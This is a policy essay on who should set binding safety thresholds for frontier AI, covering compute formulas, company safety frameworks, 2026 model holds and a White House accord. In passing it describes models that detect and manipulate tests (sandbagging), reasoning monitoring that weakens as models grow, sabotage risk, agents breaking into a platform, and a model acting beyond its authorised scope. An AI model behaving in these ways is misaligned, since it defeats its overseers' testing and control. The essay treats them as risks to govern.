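# Who should set binding safety thresholds for frontier AI models

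## What a safety threshold is and what has to be decided about it

A safety threshold for artificial intelligence (AI) is a point at which a developer must report to an authority, add safeguards, admit inspectors or stop. Either the AI model or the company that develops it can cross the threshold. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have used such thresholds for decades. AI developers first published their own in 2023, and lawmakers began writing thresholds into statutes soon afterwards.

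Safety thresholds concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, but there is no single definition of these models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, covered "dual-use foundation models", the EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and most researchers and companies speak of "frontier models". The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that these terms are not synonyms. The same model can therefore fall under one law and outside another.

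In 2025 several developers put extra safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. The report also found that risk management remains largely voluntary. A few legal regimes have started to make parts of it mandatory. The open question is who should set thresholds that a developer cannot change on its own.

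### How developers make a frontier model

Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images and other data. During pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the data through the model for weeks or months and adjust its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. The next stage, post-training, is now largely reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that pass a test or please a human judge and penalises the rest. Developers then connect the model to tools and filters and deploy it, often inside the company first. Finally, they release it to outsiders, either by providing access to a model that stays on their servers or by publishing open weights, a file of parameters that anyone can download.

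A rule can apply at any of several points in a model's development and release. Before pre-training, a developer can tell an authority the size of the model and its dataset, but it has no model to test yet. During training and before internal use, it can test unfinished versions. Before release it can test the finished model, and after release it can report accidents.

The timing of a threshold matters because a rule that applies only at release does not cover a model that the company's own staff already use, and outsiders know very little about internal use. For open-weight models, release is the last chance to act, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

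### Four things a line can measure

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts the thresholds current at the time into three kinds, according to whether they measure compute, capability or risk. A fourth kind is based on the developer rather than the model.

A **compute threshold** is a set amount of computation used in training, such as the EU's 10^25 operations. Its weakness is that it tracks risk only indirectly. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) describe how more computation goes with fewer prediction errors, which go with more capability, which in turn goes with more risk. Each of these correlations is loose, so the threshold can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

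A **capability threshold** is defined by what a model can do, such as giving real help to someone who is making a biological weapon. Companies use this kind of threshold most, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It works only if someone finds the capability, and tests can miss it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which could hide a dangerous capability until after release. Developers also have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one has legal consequences for them.

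A **risk threshold** sets a limit on the probability and size of a harm. Koessler and her colleagues offer a template in which the likelihood that criminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. This is the most principled kind of threshold because it directly limits the harm people fear. But nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably, and a company that must stay under a limit will be tempted to estimate low.

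Capability thresholds are easily confused with risk thresholds. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it sets its "High" and "Critical" levels by what a model can do. The framework attaches no probability to these harms or levels, so *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives it a score of zero for quantified risk tolerance.

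An **entity threshold** is based on the size of the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They are not very worried that companies will avoid the threshold by splitting the spending among subsidiaries, because courts and bank regulators already know how to treat a group of subsidiaries as one company, and so few firms work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. They worry more that dangerous models will come from smaller developers, and admit that they have no very good answer. This worry is reasonable because developers can already train a cheap model on the outputs of a stronger one, sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples, a method called distillation.

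Lawmakers can also combine these kinds. A statute could use a compute threshold to decide which developers it covers, then regulate all their risky activities, including how they protect secrets and vet staff.

### Counting training compute

Compute is the only one of the four that comes with a formula. For the models in question the standard approximation, used for instance in *UberWeb* (2026), is

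C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation). N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens, which are word fragments. The factor is six because, for every token, each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the training procedure calculates how to correct it.

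Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure as its training budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That puts the model at almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well under California's threshold of 10^26. An example in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a small model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to 7.5 × 10^22, about 1/500 as much.

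One can also estimate the total from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that speed, Llama's training would have taken 200,000 of these chips a week, though chips in real training runs do not reach it. The EU accepts estimates by either method if they are accurate to within 30%, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.

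The word "active" in the definition of N matters because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. A model with a trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active, trained on Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens would need about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. It would fall below the EU's line despite having more than twice as many parameters as Llama.

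In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the computation used in pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. A year later Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates of 10 to 20% for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Since then, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, so a count that stopped at pre-training would now leave out much of what makes a model capable.

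The recitals of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in the compute total. Someone then has to decide whether to count failed runs, restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and experiments that contributed nothing to the model. Two jurisdictions can reasonably answer these questions differently.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Training compute at the frontier was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, and at that pace the largest runs grow tenfold in about 20 months. On optimistic assumptions, they estimated that the chip time for a training run costs roughly $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, and chips keep getting cheaper. A threshold that once covered a few very large companies therefore comes to cover many smaller ones. That is a reason to raise it, but there is also a reason to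 lower it, because better algorithms get more capability from the same compute.

### Lines that trigger duties and lines that forbid

Given all these defects, why would any legislature use compute? Mostly because of what happens when a developer crosses the line.

Trigger lines only bring a developer under a rule. A developer whose model passes the EU's line of 10^25 training operations must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but it may continue to train and sell the model. Stop lines forbid the next step, such as releasing a model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon. In practice, most stop lines forbid that step only until certain safeguards are in place.

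Trigger lines and stop lines need very different evidence. A false alarm at a trigger line means some extra paperwork and testing for a developer, while one at a stop line can make the developer lose a product and deprive the public of whatever good it would have done. Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb, which seems right, is therefore to attach light duties to crude measures that are easy to take and heavy duties to measures that track risk more closely. They propose using compute to identify which models deserve a closer look, and capability tests to determine which safeguards those models need.

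Many disputes about thresholds confuse the two. Critics of California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, objected to its line at 10^26 operations, and no research shows that models above that line are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The objection would have been nearly decisive if the bill had banned such models, but it mainly required their developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care. The objection is weak against duties of that sort, and Ball and Ramakrishnan, who dislike compute lines, concede that the law uses proxies all the time.

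A better objection to a compute threshold is that it can miss strong models, which are what it is meant to catch. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could predict capabilities from scale only while bigger pre-training runs were the main source of progress.

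A reason to use compute as a filter can also be mistaken for a reason to cap it. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), lawmakers chose compute mainly because it is an easy way to spot possibly dangerous systems in advance. That is a good reason to use a compute threshold as a filter, but banning training above the same threshold requires a further argument.

### Five questions for every threshold

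Heim and Koessler give policymakers a checklist: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric picks out those models, at what value, and what to require above it. All of that concerns the content of a rule. Two rules with identical content can still work very differently if a company runs one and a court enforces the other. A comparison of real cases needs these questions:

1. **What does the line measure?** Compute, capability, risk, the size of the developer, or some mixture.
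2. **Who draws the line, and who can move it?** A legislature can write a number into a statute. It can also order each company to write its own thresholds and then hold the company to them, in which case the company is still the one drawing. Koessler and colleagues want companies to start defining risk thresholds now, but call regulators the most legitimate actors to do it, since the task comes down to how much danger a society will accept.
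3. **What follows from crossing it?** A report, a test, a new safeguard, an inspection, or a halt.
4. **Who checks?** A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model. To check a capability, an outsider needs access to the model itself, and the developer controls that access. A good test of any threshold is whether several evaluators with the same access would reach the same verdict.
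5. **What happens to a developer who ignores it?** Possibly nothing.

### What makes a line binding

The answer to the last question determines whether a threshold is binding, meaning that someone other than the developer can enforce it with a penalty or an order to stop.

A company's promise fails this test because, even after honouring a published threshold for years, the company can rewrite it just before a launch that would breach it. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own safety commitments within two years. ARI is an American advocacy group promoting a federal law, so its count deserves some caution, but it is right that no external standard prevented this.

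A contract is stronger. If a developer promises a government customer that it will test a model before delivery and then doesn't, the customer can cancel or sue. But only the parties can enforce a contract, and they can agree to change it without asking anyone else the model might harm.

A statute binds every developer it covers, with or without its consent, and the state can fine or halt those who disobey. But a statute can require only that a company publish a safety policy, and let the company decide how good the policy is. ARI complains that no law requires safety practices to be adequate to the risk. That is a better description of the United States than of the EU, where developers of the largest models must assess and reduce systemic risks.

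Guidance on a statute can have a weaker legal status than the statute itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how the Commission reads the AI Act. The Commission states that the guidelines do not bind developers but that it will base its enforcement on them, which gives developers a reason to follow them anyway.

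A treaty binds states. It applies to a company only when a state passes or applies a domestic law. If the state does not, only other governments can respond, by protesting, imposing sanctions or withdrawing from the treaty.

One case in between is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes rules for its own members under a government supervisor. A Lawfare article on plans for such a body in AI describes rules that would have the force of law, with appeals to the supervisor and then to a federal court. A threshold set by industry in this way would therefore be binding.

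There are three broad answers to who should set safety thresholds. The companies that build frontier models could set the thresholds themselves. National authorities could set them for every developer under their jurisdiction, directly or through bodies they license. Or governments could agree on common thresholds and have an international body oversee them.

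## Thresholds that companies set for themselves

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a set of promises to governments called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework that sets out the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" and how it would stay below them. If safeguards could not keep a risk below its threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024).

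Signatories had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish their thresholds, and most of the best-known developers now have a framework. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, compares developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Around the end of 2025 it listed twelve developers with a published policy, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. At least four of the original 16 signatories were therefore missing, and the British government's record, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organisations have signed since. The commitments are voluntary, so signatories that published late or not at all faced no penalty.

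The companies promised risk thresholds, but their published frameworks mostly contain capability thresholds. Each company judges for itself whether the risk that remains after safeguards is tolerable.

### How a safety framework works

A developer first names the capabilities that worry it and describes the point at which each becomes dangerous. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar threshold, called High, for a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Assistance is "counterfactual" if it goes beyond what novices could get from the tools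 available in 2021.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In September 2025 it added one for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in high-stakes contexts", according to *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework with New AI Risk Domains*. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, released in April 2026, introduced a second kind of threshold, tracked capability levels, in some domains.

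OpenAI sets thresholds only for capabilities that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the capability to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, it must be something people could not have done in 2021 without frontier AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement meet all five. OpenAI thinks nuclear weapons and a model's tendency to undermine its own safeguards do not, so it lists both for further research without setting thresholds for them.

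The developer then tests its models during development and before release. A test can be a set of exam questions, a hacking exercise on a sealed network, or a trial in which volunteers attempt laboratory work with the model's help. OpenAI releases models so often that it relies on quick, automated tests, and it occasionally runs slower studies to check that the quick tests still work.

Comparing the results with the threshold takes the most judgement, because the threshold is a description and the tests produce scores. Anthropic at first specified its tests in advance, but stopped in October 2024 because fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold itself. Its staff then had to argue from all the evidence that a model was still far enough below the threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise describes a broad assessment that ends in an explicit decision on whether the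 risk is acceptable.

When a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back. In May 2025 Anthropic activated safeguards called ASL-3 for its strongest models. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. OpenAI requires a model rated High to have safeguards against misuse before release and protection against theft during development. A model rated Critical, the next level, needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. It is much less clear how good the safeguards must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, approves of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but finds it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

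Finally, someone makes and records the decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, which the company publishes with redactions every three to six months, and they have the final say on whether a model goes ahead. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, only when a major part of their case is that other companies' models pose much of the same risk anyway. DeepMind added a governance section in April, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls that section thin and concludes that the company still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

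Because each company writes its own thresholds, two companies can set very different ones for the same danger. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to cross Anthropic's is to double the rate of progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold total gain, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it is a superhuman AI researcher, or if it produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 (for instance, in four weeks) and this pace is sustained for several months. A company whose models tripled the pace would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but might still be well short of OpenAI's. But when a model crosses OpenAI's threshold, the company's rule is to halt development until it has specified adequate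 safeguards, whereas Anthropic mainly plans to tighten security, monitor its own AI development closely and publish reports that an outsider has reviewed.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. The company had committed "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", whatever its competitors did. But version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" by other means until it could put the required safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole commitment with version 3.0.

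Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in a post on the same day. First, the company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Second, American politics had moved towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to build the safeguards that the most capable models would need. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers is "currently not possible".

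The policy also argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and promises to delay a model in only two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those over its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least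 as good.

Neither promise applies if a rival with weak safeguards is close behind and Anthropic cannot show that its own model is safe. That situation is likely in a close race, and it is when a commitment to stop would matter most. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy such a model has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic's new policy is therefore hard to reconcile with the plain meaning of what it signed, although it could answer that Seoul left each company to define "intolerable" for itself.

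In Anthropic's favour, it changed the rule openly. It says it considered keeping the pledge and defining its future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy does not cover, and by November 2026 it had taken similar steps. It postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models.

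Anthropic paused the release of advanced models within days of a stock market debut that valued it at $2 trillion, a figure that later fell to about $1.3 trillion. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on "costly delays". Dropping the pledge did not end the company's self-restraint. But no rule required these delays, and Anthropic can end them whenever it is satisfied with its own progress.

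### Astra and OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI reached its own stop line in August 2026, a few weeks after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, given the right tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out such capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It still called the evidence preliminary on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

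Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version did not yet contain that standard, so OpenAI had to write it while the model was pending. In the meantime, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), reported a two-week pause in one kind of training. OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework and introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

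OpenAI then released Astra in September but reserved its full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

On a literal reading, OpenAI probably followed its own rule. It did not find that Astra had crossed the threshold until 1 September, and it announced the safeguards at the same time, so the duty to halt may never have applied in full. But OpenAI chose the date of the finding, wrote the missing standard and judged that it had met it. A court or an inspector would want someone else to make at least one of those decisions.

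OpenAI's decision to shelve its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is better evidence of self-restraint. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it was holding the model back to meet its safety standards.

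None of the framework's High or Critical thresholds covers this problem, because they all concern what a model can do, and GPT-6.1 Astra's fault was that it did things nobody had asked for. The framework does require a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, for models with High or Critical capabilities. But it sets no threshold for how much misalignment is too much, so OpenAI relied on judgement when it shelved the model. OpenAI deserves credit for giving up a flagship release when no clear written rule required it to, but its written rules did not cover a danger serious enough to stop a release.

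OpenAI has since made its process stricter. It trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. But its new description is still vague about who checks the result, since determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Outsiders can also hardly tell whether the team responsible for this work still exists. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

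### Can capability tests support a binding rule?

Anthropic and OpenAI both had to act on tests that gave no clear answer. A company can respond to doubt with extra caution without having to prove that the caution is needed. But a regulator that wants to stop a model must defend its finding against a developer with more data, better access and a lot of money at stake.

One difficulty is that models outgrow the tests. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer rely on low scores as good evidence that a model could not help much with a weapon. But high scores do not prove that a model could help much, since answering questions about a pathogen is very different from growing one. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a large laboratory trial to resolve the question, but the results were also ambiguous,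 and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of its attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably record a failure. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

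If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten attempts and 92% in fifty. An attacker who can see when a break-in has worked will keep trying, so the figure for fifty attempts is closer to the real danger than the figure for one.

Developers do not always test this thoroughly. Anthropic (2026) admits in its record of policy changes that some of its early tests did not use repeated attempts of this kind, or prompts that make a model reason step by step before answering. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. It had also intended its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from a threshold, but found that it could not predict capabilities well enough. In October 2024 it replaced these details with a general requirement to match the effort of a likely adversary. That is sensible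 for a company, but in a statute it would invite disputes over how much effort a likely adversary makes.

A model that can tell a test from real use can distort its results, and Anthropic's policy accounts for AI that can "detect and manipulate testing". OpenAI uses the word sandbagging for a model that performs differently in a test than it would in reality. Under its framework, testers can either find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assume a conservative upper bound for what the model can do. The second option requires an estimate of how far the test understates the model's abilities. For a very capable model, a cautious tester may have to assume that it is over the threshold whatever its score.

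OpenAI partly relies on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, since a model that writes out its plan to cheat is easier to catch. But OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek technology press.

Because of these problems, companies have begun to say that they "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for AI research. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like, so it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Its policy would have required the report only if the model had crossed the threshold.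 The meaning of that threshold has also kept changing. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross it if AI sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down by as much, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Whether such tests can support a binding rule depends a lot on who bears the burden of proof. If a regulator may act only after showing that a model has crossed a threshold, ambiguous results will nearly always favour the developer, who will then have little reason to improve the tests. Requiring the developer to show that the model is still below the threshold gives it a reason to improve them, because ambiguous results then count against it. This second rule will cause false alarms, which do far less harm when they lead to an extra safeguard than when they lead to a ban. Present tests therefore seem good enough to support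 a duty to add safeguards, but a duty to stop would need either better tests or a legislature willing to halt some harmless models.

### Should developers draw their own lines?

One argument for letting developers set the thresholds is that they see unfinished models, training data and internal use long before anyone else does. Another is that they can act faster than any legislature. OpenAI, for example, announced its doubts about Astra the day after it reached them, based on tests from the previous few days.

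But these are stronger reasons to make developers produce the evidence and report it quickly than to let them decide how much danger everyone else must accept. That decision takes no special knowledge of machine learning. OpenAI seems to agree in part. According to InfoCom, the company thinks society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

Companies' ability to revise their thresholds is a better argument for letting them set their own. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026, and some of the changes corrected mistakes. The first version treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. By October 2024, Anthropic had concluded that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify those safeguards, and it made that level a trigger for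 further testing instead. If a statute had contained the original threshold, developers might have spent years complying with a rule that Anthropic no longer supported.

A company that sets its own rules can also relax them when they become inconvenient. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and it first activated ASL-3 the same month. The company argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. It had earlier extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, after finishing one round three days late.

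Both explanations are reasonable, but an outsider cannot easily tell a correction from an excuse when the company that benefits from a change also approves it. Anthropic's board must approve each revision after consulting the trust, and the company publishes a list of the changes, but the public cannot block them. Laws in California and Europe have begun to require published frameworks, and in May OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate document for those duties. It describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law, and those practices remain voluntary.

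Defenders of self-set thresholds also point out that good practices spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives an example from recruitment. When new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies soon take an interest in the practice. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical reply, welcomes the effect but objects that Anthropic must stay near the front to have this influence, which pushes everyone to build stronger models faster. The objection has force, and Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field.

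A developer that holds back a model loses revenue and perhaps its lead, but if this prevents a disaster, everyone benefits, including its competitors. It will therefore tend to stop less often than the public would want, even if its managers are sincere. OpenAI itself has complained about this problem. According to InfoCom, the company put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI and Anthropic did hold models back in 2026, which is more than many critics expected, but both had unusual reasons for caution that year. A threshold also has to work for a developer with less money, less public attention or less interest in safety.

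By late 2026 the leaders of both companies were asking for common rules. Amodei called for legislation and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on capability. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because the company calculated them with internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

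## The White House accord and voluntary testing

OpenAI and Anthropic had by then signed the same text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but it contains no limits. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) President Trump and executives of six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. The chief executive signed for every company except OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, signed instead. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

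### What the six companies promised

The accord is one page long and commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits". The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that the models do not hack into systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and that any faults get fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives reports from both the internal team and the external assessor, and oversees the fixes.

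The weakness is that the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer that plans to test its models for hacking skills once a year, and does so, would pass, even if every expert thought it should test them monthly. If an auditor finds a fault, the four layers don't require the company to stop training, delay a release or tell the government.

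The accord also sets no numerical threshold for compute, capability or risk. It does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It covers only those who signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

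On 3 December the White House announced a timetable for the companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They only "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), so they will still be writing the standards themselves.

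President Biden obtained similar pledges from many of the same firms in July 2023. Those pledges at least had a rough threshold, since they applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then released, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Biden followed them with an executive order, which Trump revoked. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledges and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger for *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (2026) that Biden's team pursued the order because it knew pledges would not be enough.

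Sanger thinks the new accord goes further in one respect, because the companies agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. The four layers contain no such commitment, though Anthropic and OpenAI had separately promised embedded evaluators earlier that month.

### A classified threshold with no duties attached

The Trump administration had already set its own threshold through Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order in the Federal Register, has no equivalent for biological or chemical weapons.

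A public authority sets this capability threshold, but a developer that crosses it takes on no duties. The developer may ask the government whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licences or permits for new models.

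The agencies finished the detailed framework by their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 September, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret the next day, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and there is no sign that the White House has released it since.

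Some of this secrecy makes sense. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers would learn which skills to look for. But developers cannot plan around a secret threshold, and the public cannot tell whether the NSA has moved it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a simpler compute or capability screen, so that developers know when to expect a review. That seems right, and it would use compute only to select models for review.

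The arrangement may not be fully voluntary in practice. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer attributes the decision on Anthropic's models to a struggle for influence among people close to the president. The government can therefore still hold back a model even though it disclaims any power to license models, and a developer may have no way of knowing beforehand what would lead it to do so.

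### The government's testing centre

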